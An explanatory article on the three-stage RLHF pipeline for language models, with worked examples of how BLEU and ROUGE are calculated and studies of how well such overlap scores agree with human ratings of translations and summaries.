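# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models: the three-stage pipeline and why it replaced BLEU and ROUGE as a training signal

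## Why a language model needs a score for whole texts, and the three stages in outline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained further to score well with the second model. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and, in 2022, to build ChatGPT. Before RLHF, researchers who wanted to train on the quality of a whole text mostly used formulas that count the words and phrases an output shares with a human-written text, chiefly BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries.

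### Predicting the next token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; a sampling rule picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a complete text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out. For a text of three tokens it comes to

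$$P(\text{text}) = P(y_1) \times P(y_2 \mid y_1) \times P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2)$$

where y_1, y_2 and y_3 are the tokens in order and the upright bar means "given". Each further token adds one more factor. Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters so that the token which actually came next receives a higher probability. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.00.

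Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order and a calendar entry for 2009. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, whose later training included RLHF, answers in two sentences and stops. A web page might well continue as the first output does, so that output is not really a malfunction. But predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

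Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the gap by training the model on different data with the same loss. Labellers, the people who write example responses or judge outputs, supply good answers to a set of prompts, and the model is trained to predict those answers token by token. The prompt's tokens usually do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, but after fine-tuning it replies that the capital is Paris.

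### What imitation gets wrong

Fine-tuning of this kind is still imitation, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists three problems with stopping there. The evidence is stronger for some of these problems than for others.

One complaint about the loss is that it doesn't depend on how serious an error is. Suppose the reference text, the human-written example the model learns from, reads "The mayor quit on Tuesday". The model gives "quit" a probability of 0.2 and most of the remaining probability to "resigned". It also gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.2 and most of the remaining probability to "Thursday". The loss is 1.61 for each word, even though "resigned" would have made a good summary and "Thursday" a false one.

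Models trained this way often made things up. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The annotators found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries. One fluent and otherwise on-topic summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, which the article did not support. These results don't establish that the loss was the cause, because the systems were early by today's standards and the journalists' summaries used as training examples often contained facts missing from the articles.

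Another complaint is that imitation copies poor examples along with good ones. Kang and Hashimoto (2020) explain why in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*. The loss on a reference text grows without limit as the probability the model assigns to it approaches zero, so training pushes the model to assign some probability even to bad examples. They sorted 300 headlines from Gigaword, a summarisation dataset, and found that 35% required a fact absent from the source text. One headline has Microsoft releasing its software on "Thursday", though the source names no day. A model trained to produce "Thursday" there will insert days of the week elsewhere. The average loss on such headlines was 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the source, so the bad examples have a disproportionate effect on training.

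Even a correct demonstration can train a model to make up facts. In its post launching ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) observed that the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, whereas a demonstration reflects what the labeller knows. If a labeller gives the date of a battle from memory, a model that hasn't learned that date is trained to produce one anyway.

The remaining complaint is that generated text can drift away from the training examples. A model trains by predicting each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from its own output, including its mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) call this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The risk grows with length. As a rough illustration, if each token had an independent 1% chance of taking the text somewhere unlike the training examples, a 100-token summary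 would have a 63% chance of going astray at least once. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) makes the same argument about present-day fine-tuning, that small errors add up as the text grows.

How much this matters in practice is less settled. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) reports that a small current model, trained on the text of larger ones, accumulates errors rapidly once it has to continue its own reasoning. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), changing a fact that a model had already committed to cut the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, it made no detectable difference whether the inserted fact was true, so the drop is weaker support than its size suggests for the idea that one false statement leads to another. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites 2019 work in which Schmidt questions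 how large the effect is in open-ended text.

### From single tokens to the complete text

One remedy for drift is to have the model continue its own output during training, but the reference text can supply a target for each word only while the output stays in step with it. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The target for the fifth word is still "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". Once the model writes freely, somebody or something has to judge the text it actually wrote. The natural way to express that judgement is a function that takes the prompt and the complete response and returns one number.

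A score for the whole text can, in principle, address the other complaints too. It can fall sharply for an invented fact and stay the same for a synonym. Low scores also mark responses the model should avoid, whereas imitation only gives it examples of what to produce.

The argument is not conclusive. A labeller could strike out a wrong word, and training could make that word less probable in that place, without any score for the whole text. By simply dropping the training examples with the highest loss, Kang and Hashimoto trained a model whose summaries matched the human references on factual accuracy. Labellers can also make careless judgements, just as writers can produce careless examples. But some faults can't be traced to a particular word. A summary that leaves out the main point may contain nothing to strike out, so only a judgement of the whole summary will catch the omission.

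The two main candidates for the score are a formula that compares the output with a reference text and a reward model. BLEU and ROUGE are formulas that measure overlap by counting shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). They take little compute and give the same score every time, but they need a reference text for every prompt. A reward model learns from people's choices between responses and can then score any response without a reference. Ziegler and colleagues used a reward model for tasks where "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". A reward model is also a proxy, because it estimates human judgement from a limited sample.

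### Evaluating a model and training one

Either kind of score can be used to compare a finished model's outputs with those of other models, or to determine how a model's parameters change during training. BLEU and ROUGE were first used for evaluation, and Ranzato and colleagues later used them as training signals.

Training requires a more reliable score than evaluation does. A score might be right about 990 of every 1,000 possible summaries but give top marks to the other ten, which are nonsense. If a model hardly ever writes those ten, the score still yields a fair average when used to evaluate it. Training on the same score raises the probability of the highest-scoring summaries, which are the nonsensical ones. A score can therefore rank existing models sensibly and still be a bad thing to optimise. For the same reason, a high score on the measure used in training is weak evidence that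 training worked, and somebody has to check the result by other means.

People can evaluate a model by reading a few hundred outputs, but they cannot practically score every output during training. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the 2020 project, reports that one million summaries were scored during reinforcement learning. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already found direct human reward prohibitively expensive for game-playing systems in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They instead asked people for a small number of judgements and let a model extrapolate from them.

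### One forum post through the pipeline

Stiennon and colleagues worked with Reddit posts, each with a short summary written by the post's author. In one, a 20-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow. He and the girl will cycle half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and excited, and would like tips on what to bring and do.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a pretrained model to predict the summaries people wrote of their own posts, using a filtered set of 123,169 posts. This author's summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship" and calls him "terrified", which is stronger than anything in the post, so the example is slightly inaccurate. The fine-tuned model's summary mentions the date and the beach but omits that this is his first date.

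Next, a labeller reads a post with two summaries and picks the better one, which here might be the one that mentions the first date. The project's published dataset holds 64,832 of these choices. A reward model then trains on them until it tends to give the preferred summary the higher score, perhaps 1.3 against 0.4. It can then score summaries that no labeller has read.

In the last step the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the name in reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy produces a summary and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more probable. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The trained policy summarised the post as a first ever date,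 a bicycle ride to the beach and a request for tips from someone "a bit nervous and excited". The researchers picked this post because it was short, so it shows how the steps fit together but is weak evidence of how well they work in general.

Researchers count the steps of this method differently. Stiennon and colleagues count three, starting after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's post on the same project includes fine-tuning and lists four. Ouyang and colleagues also include it, but they count three because they treat collecting comparisons and training the reward model as one step. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Liu, Shi and Sun call the same procedure "three-stage" or "two-stage", depending on whether they count fine-tuning.

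| Account | Supervised fine-tuning | Comparisons | Reward model | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | before the count | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI, post on the same project | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Liu and colleagues, "three-stage" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Liu and colleagues, "two-stage" | before the count | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The work is the same in every row. A count that starts with the comparisons includes only the steps that involve feedback, while one that starts with fine-tuning includes everything done to a pretrained model.

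### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues first used the pipeline to train simulated robots and Atari players. They showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate, such as a backflip. People compared clips while the reward model and policy were being trained. Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, for continuing texts in a given style and for summarising. Stiennon and colleagues used larger models, collected comparisons in big batches and supervised the labellers more closely. Ouyang and colleagues extended the task from summaries to the range of requests that customers sent to GPT-3, producing InstructGPT. ChatGPT followed in 2022, and OpenAI said it was trained with the same methods, with slight differences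 in how the data were collected. By November 2026, Lambert described RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also included supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

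## How BLEU and ROUGE are calculated

Developers of translation systems needed to know from day to day whether a change had helped, but human evaluations could take weeks or months. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed a formula to stand in for human judges when results were needed quickly or often. The name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". The method assumes that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human one, the better it is. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes BLEU as the standard measure of translation quality for over two decades.

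### BLEU step by step

BLEU starts from precision, the share of n-grams in the candidate (the text under evaluation) that also appear in a reference text. Plain precision is easy to exploit. In Papineni and colleagues' example, the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and one reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words appear in the reference, so the precision is 7/7.

Clipping fixes this by counting an n-gram no more often than it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in "The cat is on the mat", so the clipped precision is 2/7. For n-grams of length n, the formula is

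$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in candidate},\ \text{highest count of } g \text{ in any one reference}\big)}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in candidate}}$$

where g stands for each different n-gram in the candidate. For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the matches in all the sentences, adds up the n-grams in all the sentences, and only then divides.

BLEU repeats the calculation for n-grams of one, two, three and four words. Matches on single words mostly show that a translation has the right content, while longer matches show that it reads fluently. Precision falls steeply for longer n-grams, so single words would dominate an ordinary average. BLEU therefore takes the geometric mean, which multiplies the four precisions and takes the fourth root. Halving any one of them lowers the score by the same 16%.

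Very short candidates can still score too high. Against a 16-word reference, the candidate "of the" can have a precision of 2/2 on single words and 1/1 on word pairs. The usual remedy is to combine precision with recall, the share of the reference that the candidate reproduces. Papineni and colleagues rejected recall because BLEU allows several references for each sentence. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" contains more of their words than "I always do" but is clearly worse.

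They added a brevity penalty (BP) instead:

$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here c is the total length of the candidates, and r is the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to the candidate for each sentence. Output half as long as its references keeps 37% of its score, and the candidate "of the" would keep less than a thousandth. Candidates that are too long need no separate penalty, because the extra words already lower their precision.

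A BLEU score lies between 0 and 1, though researchers usually multiply it by 100. Good translations can score well below the maximum. A human translator in the 2002 BLEU paper scored 0.26 against two reference translations and 0.35 against four.

### ROUGE and the case for recall

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, adapted the idea to summaries. The name stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", and the simplest version, ROUGE-N, divides the matches by the length of the reference instead of the candidate:

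$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{number of matching } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words. When there are several references, ROUGE compares the candidate with each one separately and keeps the highest score.

The preference for recall came from the way people were already judging summaries. At the Document Understanding Conference, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, judges went through a human-written summary piece by piece and marked how much of each piece's content the system's summary expressed. The basic content score penalized omissions but not additions. Lin and Hovy (2003), in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, chose a recall measure to match. Piled-up synonyms were not a problem because each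 evaluation used only one human summary. The tasks also set a length, such as 100 words, which limited how much a system could gain by writing more.

Lin and Hovy also found that BLEU's mix of short and long n-grams worked poorly for summaries. On single-document summaries from 2001, a recall score that combined n-grams of one to four words had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking of systems, where 1 means an identical order. A score that used only single words, with common words such as "the" removed, reached 0.99. Lin and Hovy suggested that this was because most of these systems copied whole sentences from the source. Such sentences are already grammatical, and longer n-grams tend to reward grammar more than content.

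ROUGE-L needs no fixed n-gram length. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words and the candidate has n, then

$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

where R is recall, P is precision and β sets how much recall counts. With β at 1 the two count equally, and the result is called F1. The conference set β so high that only recall mattered.

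Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one pair of adjacent words with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives the first 3/4 and the second 2/4, because only the first keeps "police" before "the gunman".

For longer summaries, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence and counts the reference words that appear in any of these matches, so the score depends on where the software divides the text into sentences. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, tested this on summaries that copied the first three sentences of a news article. Leaving the summaries undivided lowered ROUGE-L by 11.2 points out of 100. Researchers now normally report F1, although the "R" in ROUGE stands for "recall". Switching from F1 to recall raised ROUGE-1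 on the same summaries by 10.9 points.

### One sentence scored both ways

Suppose the reference is "The committee did not approve the budget on Monday." Candidate A is "The committee did approve the budget on Monday." Candidate B is "On Monday the panel rejected the spending plan." A reverses the meaning. B is a fair paraphrase, although a committee that merely postponed its vote would also not have approved the budget. The reference has nine words and each candidate has eight. Ignoring capital letters and the full stop, the scores are:

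| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, single words | 8/8 | 4/8 |
| Precision, two words | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Precision, three words | 4/6 | 0/6 |
| Precision, four words | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| **BLEU** | **0.61** | **0** |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 8/9 = 0.89 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 6/8 = 0.75 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 8/9 = 0.89 | 2/9 = 0.22 |

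Every word of A is in the reference. Dropping "not" creates one new pair, "did approve", and the only longer n-grams that fail to match are those containing it. The full calculation for A is

$$\text{BLEU} = e^{\,1-9/8} \times \left(\tfrac{8}{8} \times \tfrac{6}{7} \times \tfrac{4}{6} \times \tfrac{2}{5}\right)^{1/4} = 0.882 \times 0.691 = 0.61$$

B shares only "on", "Monday" and two uses of "the" with the reference. Its only matching pair is "on Monday". The longest common subsequence is two words long, either "on Monday" or "the … the". ROUGE-L can't count both because they come in the opposite order in the reference.

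B scores zero on BLEU because the geometric mean multiplies the precisions, so a single zero makes the product zero. Less contrived sentences can also score zero. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* has a reference in which a NASA rover on Mars is "battling a massive dust storm". A translation that has the rover "combating a big sandstorm" scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference.

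Smoothing avoids the zeros by adjusting the counts. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven ways to do it. One adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for n-grams of two words or more. B's precisions become 4/8, 2/8, 1/7 and 1/6, and its BLEU rises to 0.21. A's rises to 0.66, so the false sentence still scores about three times as high as the paraphrase.

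A second reference can help much more. If another translator had written "The panel rejected the spending plan on Monday", B would score 0.77 without smoothing. A's score would rise to 0.69 because the new reference has eight words, which removes the brevity penalty. B would now correctly rank above A, but this requires a reference with almost the same wording as B, and the gap is small for two sentences with opposite meanings.

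Minor settings also affect the score. Counting the full stop as a token, as Google Cloud does, raises A's score from 0.61 to 0.67. Treating "On" and "on" as different words cuts B's single-word matches from four to two. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) rescored the output of one translation system with several common ways of dividing text into tokens. The score varied by up to 1.8 points out of 100, more than the improvement many papers report. BLEU scores from different papers are comparable only if the settings match.

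### The 2002 test and the limits of an average

A few absurd scores for single sentences matter little if BLEU ranks whole systems correctly. Papineni and colleagues tested this on Chinese news translated into English by three commercial programs and two people. One person was a native English speaker, and the other was a native speaker of neither language. On about 500 sentences, with two professional translations as references, the programs scored 0.053, 0.083 and 0.093, and the people scored 0.193 and 0.257.

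Twenty judges then rated all five translations of 50 randomly chosen sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten were native English speakers who rated only readability and fluency. They ranked the systems in the same order as BLEU, and their average ratings correlated with the BLEU scores at 0.99. The other ten were native Chinese speakers living in the United States. Their ratings correlated with BLEU at 0.96, though they could not reliably tell the two human translators apart.

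These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they rest on five points and the wide gap between the programs and the people would produce a high correlation almost by itself. The two strongest programs provide better evidence. The English speakers rated them only 0.114 points apart on the five-point scale, and BLEU ranked them in the same order. When the researchers divided the test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences, the difference between the two programs' BLEU scores was statistically significant. The 0.99 figure is also weak evidence about accuracy, since a translation can lose a "not" and remain fluent.

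Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU "only needs to match human judgment when averaged over a test corpus", so it can be wrong about individual sentences. In their example, BLEU heavily penalises a system for the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" because all the references have "economy of East Asia". They argued that such errors cancel out when all systems are scored the same way and the references come from several translators with different styles.

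Combining the counts across a test set also keeps a zero precision in one sentence from making the whole score zero. If a system had produced A for one sentence and B for another, each scored against the committee reference, the combined precisions would be 12/16, 7/14, 4/12 and 2/10. BLEU for the pair would be 0.35, even though some of B's own precisions are zero. In a test set of several hundred sentences, a combined precision of zero is very unlikely.

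Reinforcement learning loses much of this protection because it scores one text at a time. If a policy produces both A and B for the same prompt, a BLEU reward makes A more likely and B less likely. Some errors will average out over thousands of prompts, but a consistent bias against paraphrase keeps pushing the policy in the same direction. Chen and Cherry's agreement figures for single sentences translated into English imply that unsmoothed BLEU matched the human preference in about 58% of pairs, counting ties as half, and that the best smoothing method raised this to about 62%. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) replaced BLEU with a related per-sentence score for training, while *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports good results from using BLEU itself to reward individual responses.

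## How far overlap scores agree with human readers

Researchers test a score by measuring how closely it agrees with people's judgments of the same texts. The level of agreement depends heavily on whether they compare whole systems or single texts.

### Systems, single texts and pairs

A system-level test averages the score and the human ratings over many texts from each system, so each system supplies one point. The 2002 BLEU experiment worked this way. A text-level test skips the averaging and checks whether individual texts with higher scores also have higher ratings. Both tests usually report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and one unusual system can change it a great deal. Kendall's tau looks only at order:

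$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the score and the human judges put in the same order. If there are no ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau. A τ of 0 means 50% agreement, which is chance level, and a τ of 0.5 means 75%. For single texts, the comparison is most informative when both respond to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward that ranks such pairs correctly.

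A score can pass the system-level test and fail the others because averaging reduces random errors. Suppose each of system X's summaries is 0.2 points better than system Y's, and each summary's score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. In a single pair, X's summary scores higher about 56% of the time. With 500 summaries from each system, X's average is higher more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all of X's summaries share, such as a penalty for paraphrasing, so a score with that kind of error can fail the system-level test too.

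### What shared n-grams miss

BLEU and ROUGE in their standard forms match exact words, so they give no credit for a synonym unless a reference happens to use it. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, compared two translations of an Arabic sentence about an Iranian, Kharazi, who was boycotting a conference. The first translation never mentions that he will stay away. It matches the four references on 27 single words, 20 pairs, 15 triples and 10 runs of four. The second has "will not attend" where a reference has "would boycott", and its counts are 24, 19, 15 and 12. The counts are similar, but when two judges rated adequacy, or how much of the reference's meaning each translation conveyed, they gave the first 3 and 2 out of 5 and the second 5 and 4.

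Overlap scores also give trivial and essential words equal weight. Google Cloud warns that BLEU can penalise a missing "a" as much as writing "ESA" for "NASA". It can even penalise the smaller error more. If the reference is "The NASA rover is battling a dust storm", changing "NASA" to "ESA" gives precisions of 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, and a BLEU score of 0.71. Changing "a" to "the" instead gives 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and a score of 0.59. Changing the article lowers the score more only because it is nearer the middle of the sentence, so more of the longer n-grams include it. ROUGE-1 is 7/8 in both cases.

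BLEU measures word order only within runs of up to four words. In an example from Callison-Burch and colleagues, a system writes that a prisoner "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." The output has 18 tokens, counting punctuation, and so 17 adjacent pairs, ten of which match a reference. Cutting the sentence at the seven pairs that don't match leaves eight pieces: three single tokens ("when", "taken" and a comma), three pairs such as "he was", and two longer pieces, "to the American plane" and "to Miami, Florida" with its full stop.

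Every matching n-gram lies inside one of these pieces, so rearranging them can't lower the score. Eight pieces can go in 8! = 40,320 orders, one of which begins "which will he was, when taken". In general, a sentence of k tokens with b matching bigrams has at least (k − b)! orders that score no lower. This number shrinks quickly as translations improve, and an exact copy of a reference has only one piece, so scrambling is less of a concern for today's systems than it was in 2006.

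Overlap scores also fail to measure coherence, the way each sentence in a summary builds on the one before. Shuffling the sentences of a three-sentence, 60-word summary leaves ROUGE-1 unchanged and breaks at most two of the 59 adjacent word pairs that ROUGE-2 counts. The version of ROUGE-L used for longer summaries matches sentence by sentence, so sentence order doesn't affect it either.

BLEU and ROUGE can miss factual errors because neither looks at the source text. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an article about Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a gunman at a school. A model's summary wrongly said that Olson opened fire. The name, the school and the words "opened fire on Monday morning" come from the article, and a reference summary of the same event would probably share many of them. The researchers found factual errors in 60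 of the 200 summaries they checked from models that write in their own words.

### When BLEU ranks systems correctly

Real systems don't shuffle their phrases at random, so these examples don't show how often BLEU misranks systems in practice. In 2005 the US standards institute NIST ran an evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation. The entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted the average adequacy ratings of seven entries against their BLEU scores. A straight line accounted for only 14% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.14), but for 87% when the top-rated entry was left out. For fluency ratings, the figures were 0.2% with that entry and 74% without it.

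For that entry, English speakers working without the Arabic chose among the machine's alternative translations of each phrase, then edited the result. The other six entries were statistical systems of the same general type, trained on the same parallel texts, and most had been tuned to raise BLEU. BLEU therefore did well among similar systems but badly on the one that produced its text differently, although the R² of 0.87 is based on only six points.

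A fully automatic program had the same problem, so human editing can't be the whole explanation. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, which translated by hand-written rules, with statistical systems on French. They trained one statistical system on only 1/64 of the available data, which left its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges who rated translations of 300 sentences put Systran's quality far above what its BLEU score suggested.

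Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to a single system and for comparing systems of similar design. They also accepted it as a target for tuning a translation system's settings until a better metric was available. This is close to training on BLEU, but it adjusted only the weights that combined the system's components. This leaves much less room to exploit a metric's faults than changing every parameter of a language model does.

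### ROUGE and ratings of news summaries

Lin and Hovy's correlation of 0.99 for single words came from 2001 systems that mostly copied sentences. Kryściński and colleagues repeated the test on 13 neural systems, most of which wrote their own sentences. They used 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories with bullet-point summaries. Five people rated each summary for relevance (whether it picked the important content), factual consistency with the article, fluency and coherence. Across single summaries, ROUGE's Pearson correlation with the ratings was between 0.03 and 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. ROUGE agreed better with people when ranking the models, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.3, meaning that both put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order. Using ten reference summaries instead of one did not improve the agreement.

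Overlap scores may agree poorly with human ratings partly because the ratings themselves are unreliable. No automatic score can agree closely with ratings that are mostly noise. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers and experts rate the same summaries, and the correlation between the two groups was close to zero. One summary stated correct facts but repeated itself ("caught on camera camera camera"). The experts marked it down for fluency, while the crowd workers treated the repetition as a factual problem.

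Better human ratings raise the correlations for single summaries only a little. *SummEval*'s three experts had all written papers or a thesis on summarisation, and they reviewed their disagreements in a second round. *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity* (2021) compares ROUGE-L with these expert ratings on 1,700 summaries and reports correlations from 0.04 for fluency to 0.23 for relevance. News summaries may be an unusually hard case, since *BLEUBERI* reports much closer agreement between BLEU and people on chatbot answers.

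Fabbri and colleagues found stronger but very uneven agreement at system level. They compared 16 models on 100 articles, with 11 references per article. The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the experts' ratings. BERTScore, explained below, compares meanings as well as exact words.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
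| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore, F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

With so few models, small differences between rows mean little. On coherence, ROUGE-2 ranks about 58% of pairs in the same order as the experts, and ROUGE-L about 54%. These low figures fit the mechanism described above.

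ROUGE-3 does surprisingly well on consistency, putting about 85% of pairs in the right order even though it doesn't use the article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this is because most of the models copied heavily. A model that copies long passages rarely gets facts wrong and also tends to share longer n-grams with the references. In their data, the average length of the copied passages had a correlation of 0.65 with consistency, nearly as high as ROUGE-3's, although it doesn't take the references into account. If that explanation is right, ROUGE was measuring copying more than accuracy, and the agreement could disappear for models that paraphrase.

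The reference summaries were also weak. Experts rated those in the CNN/DailyMail dataset 3.26 out of 5 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. Summaries by BART, a pretrained model from 2019, received 4.18 and 4.25, and copying an article's first three sentences received 4.16 and 4.14. Many references were bullet points run together, and some advertised other articles. Because an overlap score rewards similarity to the reference, a model can lose points for writing something readers prefer.

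Software settings add more uncertainty. The 13 systems that Kryściński and colleagues studied had ROUGE-L scores within 2.2 points of each other. Grusky tested a change in how text is split into sentences, and it moved ROUGE-L by about five times that range.

### Scores that compare meanings or learn from ratings

BERTScore replaces exact matching with embeddings, lists of numbers that a pretrained model assigns to each token according to its context. Tokens used in similar ways get similar embeddings. If the reference has m tokens with embeddings r₁ to r_m, and the candidate has n with embeddings c₁ to c_n, then

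$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(r_i, c_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \cos(r_i, c_j)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Each token is paired with its closest counterpart in the other text, so "quit" can earn most of the credit for "resigned". R and P then combine into F1 as they do in ROUGE-L. This deals with many synonyms, but the score is still an average over tokens and still depends on a reference. A missing "not" may therefore change it very little. In *SummEval*, BERTScore was no better than ROUGE overall.

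COMET learns from human ratings of translations. Its 2022 version, COMET-22, gives a translation a single score based on the source text and a reference. Its developers fine-tuned it on ratings from earlier years of WMT, an annual machine translation conference that also tests evaluation methods. A related metric, COMETKiwi, scores a translation using the source but no reference, much as a reward model scores a response to a prompt. The main difference is that COMETKiwi learned from ratings on a scale, while a reward model learns from comparisons.

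In 2022 the organisers of WMT's metrics task advised researchers to stop using BLEU in favour of neural metrics such as these. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested 48 evaluation methods in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, and their results complicate that advice. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level figure is pairwise agreement adjusted for how certain each difference is, and chance is about 0.5. The other figure is pairwise agreement, including ties, on translations of the same passage.

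| Method | Systems | Single passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted to give a score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25, trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22, trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| A control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

BLEU was better than COMET-22 at ranking systems and roughly matched it on single passages. GPT-4.1 ranked systems best, but on single passages it did slightly worse than a control given neither the source nor the reference. No method did well on single passages, where the highest average was 0.558.

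COMET-22 did poorly partly because some translation systems had been tuned to score well on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU's, which stayed at about 0.77. The passages were also longer and harder than in earlier years, and the languages were more varied. Lavie and colleagues say the older scores' strong results need further analysis. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. The official ranking relies on human evaluation instead.

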